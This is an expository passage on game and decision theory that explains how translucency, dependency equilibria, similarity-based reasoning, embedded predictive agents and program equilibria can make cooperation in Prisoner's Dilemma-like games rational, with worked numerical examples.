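This is the gap condition again, with a gap of d × β. Both numbers matter because detection can hurt her only if the other player would otherwise have cooperated. In the running game, a pessimist therefore needs to think detection more likely than an optimist does:

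| Chance that the other player would cooperate (β) | Lowest chance of detection (d) at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| Below 1/3 | None |

### Three other games

The same two beliefs yield predictions for other games in which individual and common interests conflict. In each game, Capraro and Halpern say that a player cooperates if she does her part in the outcome that is best for the group, and defects if she does her part in the Nash equilibrium.

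In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each may claim any whole number of dollars between a minimum L and a maximum H. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the traveller who made it also gets a bonus, and the other loses the same amount as a penalty. A traveller gains by claiming a dollar less than the other whenever the bonus is more than a dollar, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim the minimum. If d is at least 0.5, claiming the maximum is rational when the bonus is no more than (H − L) × β/(1 − d × β). With d = 0.5 and β = 0.8, this limit is a third larger than H − L.

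When d is below 0.5, the temptation to undercut by one dollar sets a second limit on the bonus. Capraro and Halpern give this limit as (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2d), but that can't be right, since players could then cooperate despite a large bonus even with no chance of detection. The inequality in their proof gives (d × (H − L) + 1 − d)/(1 − 2d), which is about $13 for claims between $2 and $100 and d = 0.1. Under either formula, a larger bonus makes cooperation harder, which fits experiments that found less cooperation with larger bonuses.

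The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each of N people has a dollar and may put any part of it into a common pool, and every dollar in the pool returns a fraction ρ of a dollar to each member. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor 1 − ρ. Someone who secretly planned to hold back would lose ρ for every other member who would have contributed but noticed the plan and held back too. Contributing is therefore rational if d × β × ρ × (N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. With d = 0.5, β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the group needs at least five people. Larger groups favor contributing because more people might notice a plan to hold back. In experiments, cooperation does rise with both the size of the group and the return.

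More players have the opposite effect in Bertrand competition, where N firms set prices between a floor L and a ceiling H. The firm with the lowest price makes all the sales, and firms that tie for lowest share them. A firm that cooperates by charging the ceiling earns nothing unless all its rivals do the same, which has probability β^(N−1). With β = 0.8, that is 0.8 for two firms but about 0.13 for ten. Cooperating can't be rational if this probability is below L/H. With β = 0.8 and a floor one fifth of the ceiling, this rules out cooperation among nine or more firms, however likely detection is. A higher floor makes undercutting safer. Experimenters have found less cooperation both with more firms and with higher floors.

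One strength of the model is that the same pair of beliefs can explain why larger groups increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another. But the predictions that match observed behavior cover only the direction of each effect. To derive them, Capraro and Halpern assume that the population includes people with every combination of d and β, so that more people cooperate when the condition for cooperating is easier to meet. They did not measure either belief. They also acknowledge that a 2002 model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever does worst, predicts all the same patterns.

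Other rival models fit the evidence less well. In one, players choose at random but favour acts with higher payoffs. It predicts less than 50% cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas people cooperated nearly 80% of the time in an experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model predicts more cooperation when the benefit rises or the cost falls. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had each participant play one of four games once. The games differed only in what mutual cooperation paid, and cooperation rose from 23% at the lowest payoff to 60% at the highest. Participants' expectations of cooperation closely followed the actual rates. In the model's terms, β rose with the payoff, so we can't tell from the result whether anyone was also worried about detection.

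Capraro and Halpern also list predictions that they believed nobody had tested. Cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma should increase with the range of permitted claims, and cooperation in Bertrand competition should increase when the maximum price rises and the minimum stays the same.

### Translucent equilibrium

So far β has been one player's guess. Capraro and Halpern also define a *translucent equilibrium*, in which everyone has correct beliefs about how often the others cooperate, and every act that a player sometimes chooses is best, given what she thinks would happen if she switched. Every Nash equilibrium is also a translucent equilibrium, because players may believe that nobody would react to a switch.

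Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both translucent equilibria of the running game. One player cooperating while the other defects is not an equilibrium, because the cooperator gets −1 and would get at least 0 by defecting, however the other player reacted. If players randomise and each believes in a detection probability d, then in equilibrium either neither ever cooperates or each player's probability β of cooperating satisfies d × β × b ≥ c. With d = 0.5, any shared rate of cooperation from two-thirds to 100% is an equilibrium, and so is zero. The concept therefore excludes low rates of cooperation other than zero, but gives little indication of which remaining rate to expect.

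The equilibria in which some people cooperate and others defect are odd because the defectors earn more. Suppose 80% cooperate and d is 0.5. A cooperator averages 1.4 and believes she would average only 1.2 if she switched. But someone who meant to defect all along averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, because in this model others can notice a change of plan but not an original plan to defect. A cooperator who saw what the defectors were earning might well wonder why she couldn't plan to defect from the start next time. Gauthier's constrained maximizers don't face this puzzle if they read people well enough, because they withhold cooperation from people who meant to defect from the beginning.

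### Could the beliefs be true?

In a translucent equilibrium, each player must be right about what the others do, but may be wrong about what they would do if that player switched. A player who always cooperates doesn't find out whether anyone would have noticed a switch.

A player who believes a switch will be detected can be right only if the other player learns of it while he can still act on it. This can happen between firms whose boards leak information or between people sitting face to face, but not in a typical experiment, where strangers choose anonymously at computers. Capraro and Halpern concede that such beliefs are "arguably inappropriate" there. They suggest that people form these beliefs in everyday life, where others often do notice, and bring them into the laboratory out of habit.

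As support, they cite findings that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous and less likely to litter. These findings make it plausible that people act as if d were higher than it is. In the laboratory, however, d is zero, so the theory explains cooperation there as the best response to a mistaken value of d, and someone who understood the set-up would defect.

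A stricter objection is that a player in a simultaneous game should not be allowed to hold such beliefs at all. Bonanno examines this objection for beliefs such as "if I cooperate, the other player will cooperate, and if I defect, the other player will defect". The philosopher William Harper held that causal independence is part of what a payoff table represents. Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of counterfactuals Halpern and Pass build on, wrote that one player's choice in such a game cannot influence the beliefs or actions of the others. Bonanno turns the objection into the condition that the set of acts a player thinks possible for the other player must be the same whichever of her own acts she considers. The beliefs in the two-state example violate this condition.

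Bonanno doubts that rationality requires this condition. On the basic definition, an act is rational if it is best given the agent's preferences and beliefs. In 2011 some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping gave up their jobs because they expected God to take his chosen people to heaven that May. By this definition they acted rationally, so one can criticise only their beliefs. The usual principles for revising beliefs give no grounds for that criticism, since they require only that a person's beliefs fit together.

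Bonanno also points out that game theorists already accept similar beliefs about other people. In Robert Aumann's example, one player knows that two others went to the same business school, but not what it teaches. She may reasonably expect the two to act alike, although neither influences the other. Bonanno concludes that a player who believes her own choice and her opponent's are correlated may hold a far-fetched belief, but is "not necessarily irrational".

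The business school example supports cooperation less than it seems to. The onlooker is predicting what two other people will do, and she needs only a correlation between their choices to do that. A player may accept that correlation, as a causal decision theorist can, and still ask whether her choice can affect the other player's.

### A leak or a likeness?

Whether translucent players reason causally or evidentially depends on why they expect the other player to switch. If the other player switches because he sees on my face that I have changed my mind, a causal decision theorist can accept every step of Capraro and Halpern's derivation, with d as the probability that my change of mind causes him to switch. The theorist's only objection would be that the payoff table omits one player's ability to respond to the other.

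The closest state might also be one in which he defects because he thinks as I do. In that case he hasn't noticed my change of mind, and my defecting is only evidence of his. The model doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the closest-state function specifies what would be different but not why. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their model could formalise "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own reasoning influenced other people's even though they know it doesn't. They apply this reading to the finding that people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's move. But that finding fits either explanation, because once I know his move, my decision can't change it or tell me anything more about it.

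A better test would be a game in which the other player has already moved but I don't know what he did, as with Hofstadter's sealed envelopes. It is too late for him to notice a change of mind, so d is zero, and a player who worries only about leaks should defect. But a player who thinks the two of them reason alike has as much reason to cooperate as before.

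## What counts as an equilibrium when one player's choice is evidence about the other's?

A player who thinks that she and her opponent reason alike expects him to reach the same conclusion as she does, for the same reasons, even though she doesn't expect him to react to her choice. Nash equilibrium doesn't account for this expectation, because it tests a pair of strategies by whether either player can gain by switching while the other's strategy stays fixed. In the running game, only mutual defection passes that test. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed other tests, in which a player who considers switching also revises what she expects the other player to do.

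### Why correlated play is not enough

Game theory already allows for correlated choices in the *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of acts at random from a distribution that everyone knows, then tells each player only their own act. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying if the others obey.

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. Two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the mediator picks "both swerve" half the time and each of the two outcomes where only one swerves a quarter of the time. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving would give 6. A driver told to swerve thinks there is a two-thirds chance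 that the other will swerve too. Obeying is then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and going straight is worth 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3, so this driver has no reason to disobey. If both obey, each gets 5.25 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, where the drivers randomise independently.

A mediator's instructions cannot sustain cooperation in a correlated equilibrium of the running game. Suppose the mediator tells me to cooperate, and I infer that the other player will cooperate with probability q. Obeying is worth 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so I disobey whatever q is. The same problem arises for any distribution of instructions that sometimes includes cooperation, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. I keep the same estimate q when I consider disobeying, because this calculation treats the instruction, but not my decision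 to ignore it, as evidence about the other player.

### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn makes the decision itself count as evidence. Take a joint probability distribution over the four cells of the payoff table. For each of my acts, it implies a probability that the other player cooperates, given that act. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player takes with positive probability is best by conditional expected payoff. Write a for the act under test, a′ for an alternative, o for what the other player does and u for my payoff. The two conditions, with sums over all the values of o, are:

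- Correlated equilibrium: Σ u(a, o) × P(o | a) ≥ Σ u(a′, o) × P(o | a)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σ u(a, o) × P(o | a) ≥ Σ u(a′, o) × P(o | a′)

They differ only in the last symbol, where Spohn has a′ instead of a. He also interprets the probabilities as beliefs about the players, so no one has to randomize.

Here is a dependency equilibrium of the running game:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
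|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Defect | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If I cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so my expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1. If I defect, he cooperates with probability 1/3, so my expected payoff is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Both acts are equally good, so both may have positive probability. The same is true for him, because he is in the same position as I am.

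The gap here must be exactly 1/3, because cooperating and defecting can both have positive probability only if their expected payoffs are equal. A larger gap would make cooperating better, and a smaller one would make defecting better.

If both players are sure to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, and requires the condition to hold in the limit. For mutual cooperation, one such sequence gives mutual defection probability 1/n, each outcome where only one player defects probability 1/n², and mutual cooperation the rest. As n grows, defection becomes very rare, but it is nearly always mutual when it happens, since a defector meets a cooperator with probability only 1/(n + 1). The value of defecting,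 3/(n + 1), therefore falls to 0, while the value of cooperating rises to 2, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

The answer depends on the sequence. If the lopsided outcomes had probability 1/n and mutual defection only 1/n², defecting would be worth almost 3. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so it shows that cooperation is rational for players who are sure they won't defect and who believe that a defector would meet a cooperator at most two-thirds of the time.

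### How many dependency equilibria are there?

The four probabilities add up to 1, so three of them can vary freely. If both players sometimes take each act, each must be indifferent between the two acts. This adds one equation per player and leaves a curve of solutions. In the running game, subtracting one player's equation from the other's shows that either the two outcomes where only one player cooperates are equally likely, or mutual cooperation is as likely as mutual defection.

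If the two outcomes where only one player cooperates are equally likely, both players cooperate at the same rate x and each gets 2x on average. Here x can be anything from 0 to 1, so these equilibria range from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally likely, one player cooperates at rate x and the other at rate 1 − x, where x lies between 1/4 and 3/4. At one extreme, both players cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and the same player cooperates alone the other half of the time. She gets 0 on average and the other player gets 2. She can't do better, because given these beliefs she expects 0 whether she cooperates or defects. The example in the table belongs to both families of equilibria.

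Spohn thought computing his equilibria was "a messy business", because even two-person games lead to quadratic equations. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, studied these equations using algebraic geometry, which deals with the shapes that polynomial equations define. They call the set of solutions the Spohn variety, and the Nash equilibria are points on it where the players' choices are independent. With two players and two acts each, the variety is usually an elliptic curve, a kind of smooth curve. The running game is an exception because its symmetry breaks the curve into pieces. *Bach or Stravinsky*, another name for Battle of the Sexes, is also an exception, according to *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which describes software for computing such varieties. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, extended the analysis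 to acts of probability zero.

The set of solutions grows quickly in larger games. For typical payoffs, the number of independent conditions is the total number of all players' acts minus the number of players. Two players with three acts each have nine probabilities, one for each pair of acts. Eight of these can vary, and there are only four conditions, so the solutions form a four-dimensional set, whereas Nash equilibria are usually isolated points.

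*Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, shows that no player in a dependency equilibrium gets less on average than they could guarantee themselves, which is 0 in the running game. It also shows that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma, symmetric or not.

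The concept also allows some very bad outcomes. Suppose the two footballers, who score only if they run the same way, are certain to run different ways, with each equally likely to be the one on the left. Given that I go left, my teammate goes right, and given that I go right, he goes left. Both choices are worth nothing to me, so neither is better than the other, and the same is true for him. This pattern is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and his co-authors accept such cases. They suggest that players might also have to choose an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone, which would make cooperation mandatory in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they leave open how players should select an equilibrium.

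### Spohn's causal defence

Spohn set his idea aside for many years because it seemed "of doubtful sense". When players move simultaneously, neither act can cause the other, so if each player's choice depends on the other's, the players seem to believe in a causal loop.

His answer relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The two suspects in the original story committed crimes together for years before the police put them in separate cells, so they had plenty of time to shape each other's beliefs and desires. Those beliefs and desires cause what each does now, so their choices can be correlated even though nothing passes between the cells.

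Causal decision theorists usually exclude this by treating an act as an intervention, which has no causes inside the model. Spohn objects that an agent's act does have a cause, namely her decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and view of her options. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003), he builds "reflexive" models, in which agents include their own present and future decision situations among the causal variables. He uses them to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem without backward causation, and then for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players remain free to break the entanglement of their decisions, in which case they defect.

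A common cause explains the correlation between the players' choices, but causal decision theorists never denied that such a cause could exist. The gene in Nozick's story of the would-be scholar is also a common cause. The "tickle" defence applies here too, since I may already know the beliefs and desires through which the common cause works.

Spohn and colleagues have a partial answer. In their fullest model, the probabilities describe a social pattern of mental set-ups, as an outside observer would see it, and a fixed rule of rationality determines how a player with each set-up acts. They then ask whether a player can be content with her part in the pattern. She can be content if no set-up she might find herself in has a lower conditional expected payoff than another. But this is close to Gauthier's question about which disposition is best to have, and it leaves open what a player who knows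 her own set-up should do.

Two players also need a way to arrive at the same joint distribution. Spohn and colleagues prove that if each knows that the other holds this distribution and maximises conditional expected payoff, it must be a dependency equilibrium. They also suggest how such beliefs could arise from experience. Suppose a record of 100 earlier pairs shows 60 in which both players cooperated, 30 in which both defected and 5 of each lopsided kind. Someone who recorded only how often each player cooperated would see a rate of 65% and no reason to cooperate. Recording the combinations would show that 92% of cooperators met a cooperator but only 14% of defectors did, a gap of 78 percentage points. However, the players in these pairs may have made the same choice for reasons that don't apply to the next pair, such as knowing each other. Spohn and colleagues also warn that some ordinary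 ways of revising beliefs may gradually remove the correlation because they adjust each player's probabilities separately.

For two-person games, dependency equilibrium is almost the same as the "consistent evidential equilibrium" that the economists Al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed in 2015. But they interpret theirs as a mental shortcut that people use when it is too hard to work out what others will do, so players can reason this way even if it isn't rational.

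### If everyone switched together

The economist John Roemer asks players to make a simpler comparison. In a symmetric game, a common strategy is a *Kantian equilibrium* if no player would prefer that everyone switch together to another one. In the running game, cooperating with certainty is the only Kantian equilibrium, and it is also the Hofstadter equilibrium. Roemer doesn't claim that anyone's switch is evidence of anything. According to Spohn and colleagues, he presents the rule as a "quasi-moral norm" for people who want to do the right thing, and it works only in games that are at least roughly symmetric.

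Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define a concept that ranges from Nash's comparison to Roemer's. Each player has a similarity value s between 0 and 1. If I consider switching from our common strategy to another, I assume that the other player makes the same switch with probability s and otherwise keeps the common strategy. A *similarity equilibrium* is a common strategy from which no switch is profitable under that assumption. At s = 0, I assume that the other player never switches with me, so the concept reduces to symmetric Nash equilibrium. At s = 1, the other player is an exact copy, so only the best common strategy is an equilibrium.

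In the running game, two cooperators get 2 each. If I switch to defection, I get 0 if the other player follows and 3 if he doesn't, so I expect 3 × (1 − s). Cooperation is stable if

2 ≥ 3 × (1 − s), which gives **s ≥ 1/3.**

If we both defect, we each get 0. If I switch to cooperation, I get 2 if the other player follows, which has probability s, and −1 if he doesn't, so my expected payoff is 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. Mutual defection is therefore stable only if s is at most 1/3. When s is below 1/3, mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium, and when s is above 1/3, mutual cooperation is the only one. When s is exactly 1/3, switching never changes my expected payoff, so any common rate of cooperation is an equilibrium.

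For a general benefit b and cost c, the threshold is c/b. This is the gap condition again, because if we are both set to cooperate, s is how much my defecting lowers the probability that he cooperates. Kundu and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, so their threshold is 1/2.

Capraro and Halpern's formula gives the same threshold for a player who is sure that her opponent will cooperate, with the probability of detection in place of s. But their players notice only a switch to defection, whereas a similar player follows a switch in either direction. With similar players, mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium when s exceeds 1/3, but it is always a translucent equilibrium. The concept is also much less permissive than Spohn's dependency equilibrium, because the similarity value fixes the correlation in advance, while Spohn allows any correlation that would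 support the equilibrium.

### Nearly identical players

Exact copies are rare. Kundu and colleagues note that two AI agents would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions to be copies in the relevant sense. It therefore matters how much players can lose when s is below 1.

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In a two-player similarity equilibrium, each player gets at least what they would get if both switched to the same alternative strategy, whichever it is, minus R × (1 − s). A player who considers switching expects the other to follow with probability s, and otherwise gets at least the lowest payoff in the game. If the player's current payoff were below this bound, they would therefore expect to gain by switching.

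In the running game R is 4, so at s = 0.9 an equilibrium must give each player at least 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Each player actually gets 2, because mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium there. The bound is looser at s = 0.4, where it guarantees only −0.4 although the players still get 2. With n equally similar players, the possible loss becomes R × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹), because the argument now works only if all the others follow. For ten players and s = 0.9, the possible loss is 61% of the range of payoffs.

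At intermediate values of s, there may be no similarity equilibrium at all. Kundu and colleagues report such a gap in their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each set a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the dearer one gets the lower price minus 2. Suppose s is 0.45:

| Both sellers charge | Payoff now | Tempting switch | Expected payoff from switching |
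|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | to 4 | 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 5.1 |
| 4 | 4 | to 3 | 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 5 = 4.1 |
| 3 | 3 | to 2 | 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.1 |
| 2 | 2 | to 5 | 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 0 = 2.25 |

The sellers are different enough to be tempted to undercut each other, but too similar to settle at the lowest price. Randomising doesn't help, because some single price always does better than a mixture if the other seller may copy the switch to that price.

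Kundu and colleagues designed the concept to describe how language models behave when told how similar their opponent is. They doubt they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way, and they acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at every value of s.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain where a similarity value could come from. They derive the dependence between players from how an agent learns about the world. An ordinary learning agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own actions as coming from outside that environment. An *embedded* agent includes itself in what it predicts, so each of its hypotheses is a whole "universe" that gives probabilities for both the agent's observations and its actions.

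The agent starts by giving every universe some weight. For each possible act, it works out how the weights would change if it took that act. By Bayes' rule, universes in which the act was likely gain weight. The agent uses the revised weights to predict what would follow, and takes the act with the highest expected value. Meulemans and colleagues call this the *embedded best response*. Afterwards the agent updates its weights on both its act and what it observes.

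Suppose an embedded agent is about to play the running game and considers four universes: one where both players cooperate, one where both defect, and two where only one player cooperates. The agent gives the first two a weight of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each. Before it considers its own act, it gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. Cooperating would raise this to 0.4/0.5 = 80%, and defecting would lower it to 20%. So cooperating is worth 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and defecting 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent cooperates.

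One player's act does not influence the other's in any of these universes. The two acts are dependent only in the agent's beliefs, because the agent is unsure which universe it is in and treats its own act as evidence about which one. Meulemans and colleagues write that such agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in.

A causal decision theorist rejects this step. On the causal rule, which Meulemans and colleagues also describe, the agent updates on what it observes but not on its own act. The chance that the other player cooperates then stays at 50%, so cooperating is worth 0.5, defecting is worth 1.5, and the agent defects. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule, neither of which answers the causal objection. The rule makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI systems, which learn conditional probabilities and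 can't easily represent interventions.

The rule also has Spohn's problem with acts of probability zero. If no universe allowed the agent to defect, the agent couldn't work out what defecting would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent never gives any act or observation zero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

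### Where the belief in similarity comes from

Agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as two AI systems built on the same model do, or because they have found the same solution to the same problem. An agent that is unsure about these common causes will treat its own behaviour as evidence about others.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is how much learning about the agent's own policy would reduce uncertainty about the rest of the universe. In the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 0.28 bits. For an exact twin whose choice was equally uncertain, it would be 1 bit. If it is zero, the embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one. But mutual information doesn't show whether the two players' choices tend to match or differ. With the weights reversed, so that the lopsided universes have 0.4 each, it is still 0.28 bits, but the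 gap is −0.6, so the agent should defect.

They also argue that a belief in similarity follows from Occam's razor. Suppose an agent gives more weight to universes that can be described by shorter computer programs. A universe with two similar agents needs a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, since much of the same code can describe both. They prove that under such a prior the mutual information is always positive, though it may be tiny. With evenly balanced beliefs, the running game's threshold of 1/3 corresponds to about 0.08 bits, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach it.

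### What reflective oracles contribute

A Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate in the long run if its hypotheses include the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues follow earlier writers in calling this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet when agents are predicting each other. My hypotheses must include your policy, but your policy depends on your hypotheses, which must include my policy. If I add your policy to my hypotheses, my own policy may change. You then have to revise your hypotheses, and that may change your policy.

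The same difficulty affects AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. But no computer can run AIXI, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents can have hypotheses about one another without endless revision if they use a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half. A program could ask this about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability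 is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

Jan Leike and colleagues later used this device to give ordinary, non-embedded agents a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues extend it to embedded agents and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. These constructions show that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but they don't provide an agent that anyone could run or settle whether agents should use their predictions causally or evidentially.

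### The subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues analyze the long-run behavior of such agents using the *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with other agents'. The agents' beliefs can differ, but each agent must correctly predict the course of play that actually occurs. In repeated games, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in the 1990s that ordinary Bayesian agents approach a Nash equilibrium under a similar condition.

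The simplest example is a one-shot twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent has conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. The agent assigns zero probability to universes in which the two choose differently, so both cooperate, as both expected.

Two strangers who merely believe that they are twins would also cooperate and see what they expected. Each thinks that if they had defected, the other would have too. That may be false, but neither will find out while both keep cooperating, just as Capraro and Halpern's cooperators never learn whether anyone would have noticed a change of mind. For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy must be best given how similar the agents really are. Their agents approach it only under additional conditions.

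## How do programs that read each other's code cooperate?

An embedded agent treats its own act as evidence about the other player, and causal decision theorists object to this. The objection doesn't apply if one player's choice changes what the other does. This can happen when both players leave the decision to programs that read each other's code, as with the two charitable funds that publish their software.

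### Submitting a program instead of an act

In a *program game*, two people playing the running game each submit a program. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the two outputs determine the payoffs as usual. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, submitting one would just be an indirect way of choosing an act. The rules must also cover programs that never finish, for example by treating them as defecting.

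A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we can then analyse the game with ordinary tools, from the viewpoint of the people who submit the programs.

Suppose your program cooperates only with programs that pass some test. We submit our programs at the same time, so I can't affect which one you submit, but I can affect what it does because it takes my code as input. If I submit a program that passes the test instead of one that always defects, I cause the probability of your cooperation to rise from 0 to 1. That is well above the increase of 1/3 that causal decision theory (CDT) requires in the running game, so a causal decision theorist can accept cooperation without giving up any part of CDT.

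Submitting code also removes a difficulty with Gauthier's dispositions. A constrained maximizer who learns that her partner has cooperated may reconsider cooperating herself, but a submitted program runs as written.

The dispute about causation arises again if the program is itself an agent that deliberates when it runs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that such a program outputs "cooperate" only after the other side has used its code to predict that output. The output therefore comes too late to cause the benefit, and Critch concludes that CDT is not an adequate framework for describing these programs. The person who wrote the code doesn't have this problem, because they acted before anyone read it. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that program equilibrium requires only the designers to be rational and leaves open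 how the program should reason.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The idea of such games goes back to Binmore, who suggested studying players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, where each number encodes the player's whole program. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used this suggestion to design an imaginary tournament. The players wear masks, so they can't recognise individuals, but each can read its opponent's program. Howard proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

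Just before the paper went to print, Howard discovered that economist R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites two later works that contain the same program, a 1998 book by economist Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

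It takes only a few lines to prove that two exact-copy programs are in equilibrium in the running game. Suppose you have submitted one:

- If I submit the same program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and I get 2.
- If I submit anything else, your program defects. I then get 0 if my program defects and −1 if it cooperates.

Neither of us can do better than 2. The exact-copy program also does well in a mixed population. If five exact-copy programs and five unconditional defectors all play one another once, each exact-copy program earns 8 from the other four copies, and each defector earns 0.

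A program needs access to its own text to recognise a copy of itself. It can't simply contain its full text, because the copy inside it would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text, and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. The program in Howard's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC.

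The equilibrium is fragile. If I add a comment to my copy of the program, the computer ignores it and the program works exactly as before, but its text no longer matches yours. Your program therefore defects, mine does too, and we get 0 each instead of 2. Adding a space or translating the program into another language has the same effect. Howard foresaw populations of almost identical programs that cooperate only within their own type, and added that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

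One repair is to give each program a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance. Howard suggested comparing only the part of the code that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could cooperate. He compared this part to a gene. A program can't fake this label the way a mimic can grow a green beard without the disposition to help, because the label is the decision rule itself.

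Programs that imitate cooperators can exploit looser checks of the text. Filan (2026), in the podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, describes a tournament in which many entries cooperated with any program whose code contained a line that, on its own, meant "I will cooperate with you". A program can contain such a line and still defect. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words other programs checked for but defected.

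### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz extended the exact-copy idea to every finite game. Each player has a guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the running game it is 0. Now take any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, perhaps at random, and write a program with two instructions:

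1. If all the programs are identical, play your part in that outcome.
2. If one player has submitted something else, do whatever holds that player to the minimum.

If everyone submits this program and the outcome gives every player at least their minimum, nobody can gain by submitting a different one. An outcome that gave someone less could not be an equilibrium, because that person could do better with another program. The payoffs possible in program equilibrium are therefore exactly those that give every player at least their minimum. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games.

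In the running game, suppose I cooperate with probability x and you cooperate with probability y. I get 3y − x on average and you get 3x − y. Any pair of rates can be an equilibrium as long as neither average is negative, which means that neither of us cooperates more than three times as often as the other. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With these payoffs the first player gets 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the second gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The first player can't do better by switching programs, since any other program would get at most 0.

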